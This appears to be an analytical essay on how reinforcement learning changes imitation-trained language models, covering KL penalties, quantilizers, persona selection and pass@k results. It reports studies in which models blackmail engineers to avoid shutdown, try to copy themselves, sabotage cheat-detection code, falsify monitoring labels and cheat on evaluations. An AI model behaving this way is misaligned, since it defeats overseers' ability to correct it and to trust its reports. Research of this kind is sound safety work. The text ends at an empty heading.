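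A quantilizer can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the demonstrations. With q at about 1 in 22,000, its KL divergence from the demonstrator is at most 10 nats, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event only to about 1 in 45,000. A policy constrained only by the same KL limit could raise it to 52 per cent, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which greatly shrinks large ratios. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If that average is at most 22,000, the event's probability can reach about 0.5 per cent.

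Taylor's main guarantee limits harm that the score doesn't measure. Suppose the clerk's methods do an average of $10 of hidden damage per invoice. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 then does at most $100 on average, whatever form the damage takes. The guarantee requires a limit on how much hidden good the clerk's methods can do. Suppose nine of ten equally common methods each bring $100 of goodwill that the score doesn't count, while the tenth scores highest and does $900 of damage. The clerk's average hidden effect is zero, but the quantilizer picks the tenth method every time. Carey proves that if neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only the harms have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing the score, not from quantilizing.

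The ranking also has to cover whole runs rather than single decisions. If a program quantilized each decision separately with q at 0.5, it could double the probability of an unlucky choice each time, and after 30 decisions an unlucky sequence could be a billion times as likely as it was without quantilizing. Ranking whole runs avoids this but leaves little data, since the top 1 per cent of 3,835 recorded runs is only 38.

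Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. A car had to leave a valley but earned points for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, ordinary RL earned high scores but did badly at what Carey wanted, and the quantilizers did better. The strictest quantilizer, with q at 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car task and on pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that a quantilizer trained on recordings only approximates the one in the theory, so the guarantee may not hold for it.

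### Close to the imitator, far from the clerk

A KL penalty has a similar weakness, because developers measure it from an imitator of the clerk rather than from the clerk. In the earlier example, the clerk never pays a doubtful invoice and the imitator pays one in a hundred. An RL agent that is certain to pay a doubtful invoice diverges from the imitator by 4.6 nats, but its divergence from the clerk is infinite. The imitator's error looked small because it was rare, but RL will make it more frequent if that earns more reward.

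In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitation would not remove such errors. Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable model of the demonstrator, halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit in its program, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The theorem describes what happens after an unprecedented event, such as the company's first invoice in a foreign currency.

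For every program that predicts the clerk, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until the first foreign invoice and then predicts actions that maximize reward. The old records can't count against the variant, because it predicted all of them equally well. It has less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. When the foreign invoice arrives, the imitator therefore assigns every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizer would. The reward-maximizer's divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, is at most

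ln(2^Δ) = Δ · ln 2.

If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the limit is about 21 nats. The October 2024 version of the paper divides by log 2 where this derivation multiplies by it. With natural logarithms, dividing gives 43 nats, which is still a valid limit but about twice the one the proof establishes.

Switching from imitation to maximizing reward adds to the agent's divergence from the imitator only once, however long the agent then goes on maximizing reward. The agent can also imitate the clerk until the right moment without using up any of the divergence it is allowed. According to the theorem, the extra instructions have to specify the event, the reward function, a number that sets how close to the best possible reward the agent should get, and some fixed machinery. Cohen and colleagues describe the machinery as a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements, and call its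 length small.

That length strongly affects how worrying the result is. Thirty bits is less than four typed characters, and a working search procedure would probably need far more. If the extra instructions took 1,000 bits, the switch would add at most 693 nats of divergence from the imitator. An agent limited to 10 nats in total could then make the switch with a probability of only about 1.5 per cent, which is still high for a catastrophe. But an agent allowed 0.02 nats per decision would be allowed 693 nats in total after about 35,000 decisions, so even a long set of instructions would not prevent a long-running agent from making the switch.

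The theorem shows that a nearly reward-maximizing policy can be close to the imitator. To conclude that such a policy is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the reward doesn't fully capture what the designers want, that getting nearly all of it would require thwarting human control, and that the agent is clever enough to see how. Cohen's argument about the box and the camera rests on similar assumptions, so anyone who rejects that argument has less reason to worry about this one.

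In an unfamiliar situation, the agent may be able to work out what will earn reward even when the imitator cannot work out what the clerk would do, because a goal often carries over to new situations more easily than behaviour does. A beginner at chess can tell who has won a game without being able to predict a grandmaster's moves. Similarly, an agent might know that a full bank account earns reward even in a country where nobody has ever seen the clerk work.

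### Why more recordings barely help

More recordings bring the imitator closer to the clerk in familiar situations, but the amount of data does not appear in the theorem's limit. More data can help make a larger budget safe only by using up simple events that could signal the switch, since the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound.

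Their proof uses dates as events. There is always a round number ahead that takes few symbols to describe, such as "step one trillion". The proof doesn't restrict how far ahead the date may be, so the simplest one might lie beyond the agent's lifetime. But a nearer date can also be described briefly, because there is always a power of two between any step and the step twice as far along. A program can name that date by its exponent, which takes about five bits after a billion steps and about six after a billion billion, plus a fixed overhead. Going from a billion steps of data to a billion billion would thus lengthen the description of the switch by roughly one bit, or 0.7 nats.

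Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison supports the claim that new situations never run out, but it doesn't show that a trained network gives noticeable weight to the possibility that a person will suddenly become a reward-maximizer at an arbitrary date. An ideal Bayesian has to give that hypothesis some probability, but a network might never represent it.

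### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues applied RL to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

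The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They then built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore describe agents that optimized successfully, and don't show how often training produces one.

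The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence takes up very few tokens. If a friendly exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, an episode would have room for six, for a total reward of 5.4. If a silent exchange took eight tokens, an episode would have room for 32, for a total of 16. The agents with a budget of 20 nats used much of it early on to establish the silence, after which Mixtral's own predictions continued the pattern and used little more of the budget. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for agents to change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but they still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

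The researchers then doubled the length of the episodes without changing the budgets, which halved the average nats available per token. The teacher's empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, as one would expect if the switch uses most of the budget. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total divergence over an episode, because the average per token can look reassuringly small.

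They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which it chose the agent listed first in that row.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 | 14.3 |

The margins of error are about two to five percentage points, so there is little doubt that more optimization made the teacher worse and simpler, as rated by this judge.

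A budget of 10 nats is enough to let the agent always do something that the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep responding to a student with silence, so they infer that the agent moved further from people than from the imitator. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how often such silences occur in the training data. The experiment also has no comparison in which the penalty is measured from real teachers, so it can't separate the harm caused by the imitator's errors from the harm that a budget of 10 or 20 nats would allow even with a perfect imitator.

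Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment does not verify their whole theory. In the theory, policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence was probably the best strategy in the experiment, but it was simple for unrelated reasons. Mixtral is also not explicitly Bayesian, and the researchers consider both Mixtral and their RL too weak to reproduce the failure in the theorem. They do think they have shown that RL can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would hardly ever show.

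### Measuring from a more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues suggest measuring the divergence from the ask-for-help imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021). That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the clerk does, provided that the clerk's true policy is among the models it keeps. Measuring from lower probabilities can only increase the divergence, so

KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖clerk).

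An agent that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the clerk, so it cannot do anything the clerk would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The extra caution can limit how long an agent can act without asking for help. In the earlier example, the cautious imitator pays a doubtful invoice with probability 0.05, queries it with probability 0.80 and otherwise asks for help. If the clerk pays 5 per cent of such invoices and queries the rest, an agent that never asked and behaved exactly like the clerk would use 0.16 nats per invoice. It would use up 10 nats after about 60 invoices without having improved on the clerk, unless the models came to agree in the meantime. The agent must therefore be free to hand over decisions, and somebody must be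 available to make them.

Nobody has tested the remedy, because the cautious imitator is still impractical to run. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to replace it with a group of separately trained models where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also concede that keeping an agent close to human behavior could limit how far it surpasses people, and they expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

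Even a perfect version of this remedy would not solve the earlier problem with budgets. If the clerk has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the company, an agent within 10 nats of the clerk could still have a 52 per cent chance of ruining it. The remedy excludes only actions the clerk would never take, and it is hard to be sure that a human has exactly zero probability of taking any given action.

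### Mentors instead of a penalty

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL penalty. Their agent maximizes expected reward almost all the time and leaves unfamiliar situations to a mentor, either a person or a trusted AI system. The agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight.

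The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make the agent believe that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value, an average of future rewards, falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,000 and the agent otherwise expects rewards close to 1, a 0.2 per cent chance of an immediate and permanent fall to −1,000 is enough to trigger the handover. The mentor only has to know something safe to do, and need not recognize every dangerous action the agent might have taken.

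Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also prove that its reward-maximizing part never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. This addresses the foreign invoice, because a first foreign invoice is a simple, unprecedented event, and the agent would call the mentor when it arrived. But the guarantee doesn't cover harmful events that take a long description, and it no longer covers a dangerous kind of event once a mentor has caused one.

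The mentor also has to control the agent much of the time for a long period. Besides calling on the mentor for safety, the agent hands over control at random times to learn from the mentor. The main theorem assumes that at step t this happens with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ sets how much the agent values future rewards. If γ is 0.99, so that rewards about 100 steps ahead still matter, the mentor would be acting roughly 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth. Another schedule might need less help. Like the ideal imitator, AIXI is impossible to compute exactly, so the design is so far only a guide for building practical systems.

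### Do developers still use the penalty?

Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe all cutting-edge language models as RL agents that developers penalize for diverging from a purely predictive model. They cite ChatGPT and research projects from 2023 or earlier as examples. Developers have since trained reasoning models heavily on rewards for correct answers, and it is unclear how many of these newer models keep an explicit penalty.

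An explicit penalty may also matter less than the theory suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The paper also notes that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm, already limits how far each update can move the policy. But small updates can still produce a large total change. Suppose the imitator pays a doubtful invoice once in 10,000 times, and each update raises the odds of paying by 10 per cent. No update moves the policy by more than about 0.0012 nats. After 100 updates, the policy pays such invoices 58 per cent of the time and is 4.7 nats from the imitator, about 40 times the maximum sum of the individual moves.

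## Reinforcement learning applied to imitators: what trained models show

A KL penalty limits how far RL can move an imitator, but some researchers now train without one, so RL's effect on the imitator has to be determined by experiment. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared six popular RL algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They left the penalty out of all six, as two earlier projects had done, so that it wouldn't hold back learning.

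Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think RL mostly selects among human-like characters that the imitator has already learned from text. Byrnes thinks it adds a tendency to pursue goals, which is weak today but will strengthen as developers train for longer. These views lead to different expectations about whether RL gives a model new abilities and whether it changes the model's goals.

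### Choosing among characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that base models learn to simulate characters because predicting text requires it. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. By the end of pre-training it can simulate many personas, including real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots. Fine-tuning and RL then refine one persona, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. On this account, people can predict much of what the finished model will do by asking what sort of character the Assistant is.

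This resembles the Bayesian reading of RL, except that the evidence is now about who is speaking. Suppose the Assistant in the office has a 98 per cent chance of being a conscientious clerk, a 1.9 per cent chance of being a careless one and a 0.1 per cent chance of being a dishonest one. During training, the model pays a bill twice, hides this and is rewarded. A conscientious clerk might do this once in 10,000 opportunities, a careless one once in 1,000 and a dishonest one once in five. By Bayes' rule, this episode raises the probability of the dishonest clerk to 63 per cent, and a second raises it to over 99.9 per cent. The dishonest clerk would presumably also lie to the auditors, although nobody trained the model to do that.

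Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Jan Betley and others, who trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. When researchers changed the training requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broader change did not occur. Similarly, clerks of very different character might all pay a bill twice if their company asked for an example to use in a fraud course, so doing it would reveal little about any of them.

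Measurements of the models' internal activity suggest the same conclusion. In versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned like this, one group of researchers found an internal feature that strongly influenced the bad behaviour. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters, and this direction already existed in the base models. Marks and colleagues caution that reuse of pre-training features may look more common than it is, because those features may be easier for researchers to interpret than features a model learns later.

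This is good evidence that a little further training can change which character a model plays. It is weaker evidence about RL, because Betley and others trained their model to imitate written examples of insecure code.

### What the persona account may leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They note that game-playing networks trained from scratch by RL learned to pursue a goal without any characters to draw on. They argue that language models may differ because later training may teach them little that is fundamentally new, and because adapting a character that can already pursue goals is probably easier than building a separate goal-seeking mechanism.

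The first reason could weaken as developers use more RL. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in later training would give models more room to pursue goals that belong to no persona. Developers greatly increased such training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues report that the persona account did not seem to become a worse guide, though they present this as an impression rather than a measurement.

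A model might also learn to switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could enact an Alice who lies, or it could answer as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob really doesn't know, but the system still misleads its users. Checking only whether the characters are honest would miss the problem.

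One experiment shows that later training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers the Assistant a task it likes if a coin lands heads and a harmful task if it lands tails. The model had to complete the message, including the result of the toss. In one example it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The effect held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin led to each task. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

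A good predictor of human text should not favor either side of a coin, so the finished model is no longer simply predicting what a person would write. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may now affect everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired similar preferences. The comparison covers all training after the base model, including both imitation and RL, so it can't show which produced the effect.

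### A thin layer that could thicken

Byrnes accepts that today's models get most of their behaviour from imitation, and he regards them as basically fine for that reason. He argues in part that a model can learn from every token of a text in pre-training, whereas in RL with verifiable rewards it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the result passed, which is at most one bit of information. A developer could therefore use as much computing power for RL as for pre-training and still change the model much less.

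Byrnes also cites research suggesting that an RL-trained model's first answer is usually one the base model would have produced within a thousand attempts. Picking one outcome in a thousand takes about ten bits of information. Getting the same answer from an untrained network would take hundreds or thousands of bits, so on this measure RL contributes very little.

But ten bits of selection are enough to make a model always do something it used to do once in a thousand attempts. In the example of the three clerks, moving from a conscientious clerk to a dishonest one took two training episodes. Training that adds little to a model's abilities could therefore change its character a lot.

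Byrnes thinks developers can safely gain some ability if they are cautious about how much RL they add, and he worries more about systems that keep learning for years without new human data. One commenter on his February 2026 essay was moderately optimistic even about those systems. The commenter thought character training could, more likely than not, keep a language model decent while it became an excellent scientist or entrepreneur, but was less confident about superintelligence.

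Character training often has a model follow written principles and then trains it on the results. Byrnes replied that this works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone in every book lied after promising honesty, the same training would produce a liar. He therefore expects character training to become less reliable as a model moves away from its pre-training. Developers could instead use a separate judge that never changes, but Byrnes thinks a strong learner would find ways to fool it, and that weak training on the judge's verdicts would not pull back a model that had already drifted far. His argument gives developers a reason to check whether character training still works after long RL, but it doesn't establish how much RL would be too much.

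The LessWrong post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that the persona account is roughly true. It considers a model that reasons by suggesting several answers and choosing one. A persona can influence which answers the model suggests and which one it chooses. For example, if a baby is sitting between a robot and the coffee machine, a kind persona won't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. RL makes both the suggesting and the choosing more effective at the training task. If RL eventually makes the model far more capable than any person, the persona will have to judge options that no human has considered.

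The post illustrates this with the question of what a virtuous character from 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", a phrase that uses invented words. No human text contains the answer, so the model would have to extend the persona's values to the new case. The post argues that training on mathematics and programming gives no reason to expect the model to extend them as people would if they grew wiser.

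A commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superintelligent role model either, so the objection might count against almost any route to superintelligence. Another expected a persona's motives to persist as its abilities grew, so that the model would never have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. That commenter worried more about a persona that had only ever pretended to be good and stopped pretending once it had power. I find the argument that motives would persist fairly convincing for systems somewhat more capable than people, because human writing still contains comparable situations. I find it much less convincing for systems far beyond that, and neither the post nor the replies propose an experiment that could settle the question.

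### Testing for new abilities

The usual test of whether RL adds abilities is called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 measures how often the model succeeds at the first attempt, while pass@256 is a rough measure of what it can do at all.

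Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, and RL raises A to 90 per cent but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the RL-trained model could solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while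 pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained some of the base models' successes, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. They read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one sound solution. The RL-trained model had also solved 25, and 23 had a sound solution. Guessing therefore explains little of the result on that benchmark. Their evidence that the base model would readily have written the RL-trained model's solutions is weaker, because it comes from only two problems.

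When they added a light KL penalty, pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. The usual KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to its base, but it mainly penalises the model for doing things the base model would not do. Giving up a method that the base model used in 1 per cent of attempts adds only about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence. The penalty may therefore do little to preserve rare abilities, although that wouldn't explain why pass@128 was lower with it.

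In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues to support his claim that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. Their result supports the claim for the models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. They left open whether much more RL would change the result.

### Why hard problems give RL so little to learn from

A common RL method, GRPO, has the model try each problem several times and compares every attempt with the rest of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this fails on the hardest problems. The method scores attempt i as

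A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so training makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing.

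If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include at least one success about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.08 per cent for a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts. RL can therefore improve on a rare success, but that success may take a very long time to appear.

Cai and colleagues got round this by first training the model to imitate a teacher. They chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts and trained it on the teacher's worked solutions. They then applied GRPO and repeated the procedure twice. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is substantial, but it doesn't show that RL alone creates abilities, because the new methods came from the teacher.

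### Gains that losses can hide

An average score can hide new abilities if the model loses old ones at the same time, so *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. With standard RL, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. It also lost the ability to solve others, and these losses offset more of the gains as training continued. When updates were restricted to the group of problems with the lowest success rate, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

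*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that a base model could solve but its trained version could not. It recommends that researchers report these problems alongside the final score. The paper's own training method did better than the alternative mainly by preserving the model's ability to solve problems it could solve before training. The study covers one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

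Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model has already learned the subject. They first studied a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, because they could control everything it learned. For pre-training, they used a setting under which the most common of the ten digits would appear about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then applied RL with a reward for naming the right digit.

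RL reduced the range of images that the network could classify correctly within several attempts when it started from the pretrained network, but not when it started from a random one. Training on the rare digits widened the range at first, but the network gradually forgot the common ones and the range shrank again. Nguyen and colleagues also found that RL-trained language models often stay close enough to their base models for a simple linear approximation to describe them well. They conclude that RL mostly improves what a model already does, and that training on hard problems can extend its abilities but make it forget easier problems.

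If this explanation is right, long RL should help most with tasks the base model does badly. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reports such a case. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks, and it solved some problems that its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with the current model. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer limits how far the model moves from where it began. The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, so it was not purely an imitator of people.

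The share of problems a model solves within 256 attempts (pass@256) can rise without the model learning anything new. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent during RL, and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They still concluded that the base model already had the knowledge, which is possible because raising a problem's success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent raises its pass@256 from 23 to 92 per cent. They also planted mistakes in worked solutions and tested whether simple classifiers could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so RL did not seem to give the model a clearer internal sign of faulty reasoning.

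Whether RL "creates" an ability thus depends partly on how rare a success must be before we count the ability as absent. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it will almost certainly fail every attempt in a test of 256 and be recorded as unable to solve it. Raising its success rate to one half takes only about 6.2 nats of divergence on that problem. I would call this a new ability for most practical purposes, even though in theory RL has only reweighted something the base model could already do.

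That is little comfort for safety, since reweighting can also make a rare fraud common.

### Testing for changed aims

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, looks for the goals that worry Cohen. It compares models trained by RL on task success, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained by RL from human feedback. Its benchmark tests for instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help with almost any task. In one case, a model that was supposed to make money tried to copy itself. But these are finished products that also differ in data, size and safety training, and both groups had gone through some form of RL. A difference between them therefore can't be attributed to RL on task success.

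Anthropic ran a more controlled study in November 2025, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL in environments Anthropic had used for real models. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, though it was not rewarded for either. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still sometimes misbehaved when working as an agent.

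The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This drop is hard to explain if a model's aims depend only on which actions earn reward, because cheating earned the same reward either way. The persona account explains it easily, since cheating with permission is much weaker evidence of bad character than cheating without it.

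Byrnes's account fits another part of the result. RL strengthened the cheating because it worked, whether or not a decent programmer would have done it. The study suggests that RL can change a model's aims by rewarding an action like this, if the model generalizes from it to a worse character. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately gave the model information about cheating.

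Imitation can also cause such a change, as it did when Betley and others trained a model on insecure code. But with RL, nobody has to supply the bad examples. A company would probably notice that its records were full of forged invoices before it trained an AI clerk on them, but it might not notice that an RL agent had learned to forge one to make the accounts balance.

A cleaner test would train two copies of one base model on the same tasks, one by RL and the other by imitating solutions of similar quality with the same number of cheats. If both developed the same aims, the content of the examples would probably matter more than the training method. If the RL copy became more willing than the imitator to deceive people in unrelated tasks, that would support Byrnes. Neither He and colleagues nor Anthropic's 2025 study made this comparison.

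Tests on finished models are even harder to interpret. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A planner might do these things because they work, but a model playing an unscrupulous manager might also do them because novels and newspapers describe people blackmailing and fixing prices.

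In July 2026, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, four case studies of advanced models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used in monitoring AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. Coaching whistleblowers looks more like a moral stance than a pursuit of reward, so it is difficult to explain all four cases the same way. The cases show that such behaviour isn't confined to one company's training methods.

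### Cheating during evaluations

Evidence also comes from evaluations in which models behaved in ways the evaluators had not intended. METR, a research organization, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating.

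Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as success, its success rate is 70 per cent, which puts 16-hour tasks within its time horizon. If cheating counts as failure, the rate is 40 per cent, which puts them outside it. If the evaluators exclude the attempts with cheating, the rate is 57 per cent. Cheating in a test is consistent with RL having taught the model to pursue a high score, but it doesn't show that RL was the cause, because students also cheat without any RL.

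When a finished model cheats, evaluators can't tell from that alone whether RL or imitation was responsible, because the model learned from human text and then went through RL, and both shaped its behavior. To find out how much RL contributed, they would have to give the same tasks to versions of the model from before and after RL. Even then, the base model might cheat less only because it wasn't capable enough to find a way.

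## Turning a predictor into an agent with scaffolding

A developer can also build an agent from a model that has had no RL. Suppose the company gives its office imitator a written goal, access to the bank account and the mailbox, a file for notes, and a program that calls the model again after every action, thousands of times. The model's training hasn't changed, so each prediction should still resemble the clerk as closely as before, but the whole system may resemble the clerk much less because it repeats small risks many times and its own output gradually displaces the human records in its context. If the scaffold also searches among the model's suggestions, it may combine human-like steps into a plan that no human would make.

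### Repetition

If each step carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful act, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in 100,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.63.

This calculation assumes nothing outside the human range. A clerk with the same error rate would have the same 63 per cent risk over 100,000 decisions, but would take about nine years to make them at 50 a day and 220 working days a year, while an agent might take a week. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over that many steps, the company would need an error rate of about one in ten million per step, which it could not confirm by testing a few thousand cases.

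In practice, steps are rarely independent. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 the model imitates a dishonest clerk, who does something harmful at one step in 100. The average is again 1 in 100,000 per step, but now 999 runs are harmless and the other contains about 1,000 harmful acts in its 100,000 steps. Supervisors would find that run more easily than a single bad payment among 100,000 good ones. But a company running 10,000 copies should expect about ten such runs.

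### Drift

At the start of a run, most of the model's context is text written by people. After 500 steps, most of it is the model's own notes and actions and replies from other software, and the clerk left no records of that kind. The model also uses this text to infer what sort of person is writing, so a mistake can affect its later predictions even if it did no damage in the office.

For example, suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that the writer is a careful clerk, who errs in 0.5 per cent of steps, rather than a careless one, who errs in 5 per cent. Each error in the context multiplies the odds that the clerk is careless by ten. After three errors in quick succession, the two kinds of clerk are about equally likely, and the model's error rate has risen to about 2.75 per cent. It then takes roughly 50 correct steps to cancel the effect of one error.

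An ideal predictor wouldn't get worse on average in this way. Sampling from its predictions is equivalent to picking one of the two clerks at the start, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the careless one, and imitating that clerk throughout. Harmful drift therefore requires faulty predictions. The network may make errors that neither clerk would make and then treat them as evidence, or the context may describe a situation that no person has ever been in. Both seem likely for an agent that works for months.

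The context an agent works in can be very different from a test question put to the model it is built on. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of a short question that tells a model it will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent actually in this position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about a software update, and would have to work out for itself that the update meant its replacement. The agent also differs from the bare model in its available actions, its interactions with its surroundings and its internal processing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore doubt that a model's answers predict what an agent built on it will do, but they call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

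### Search

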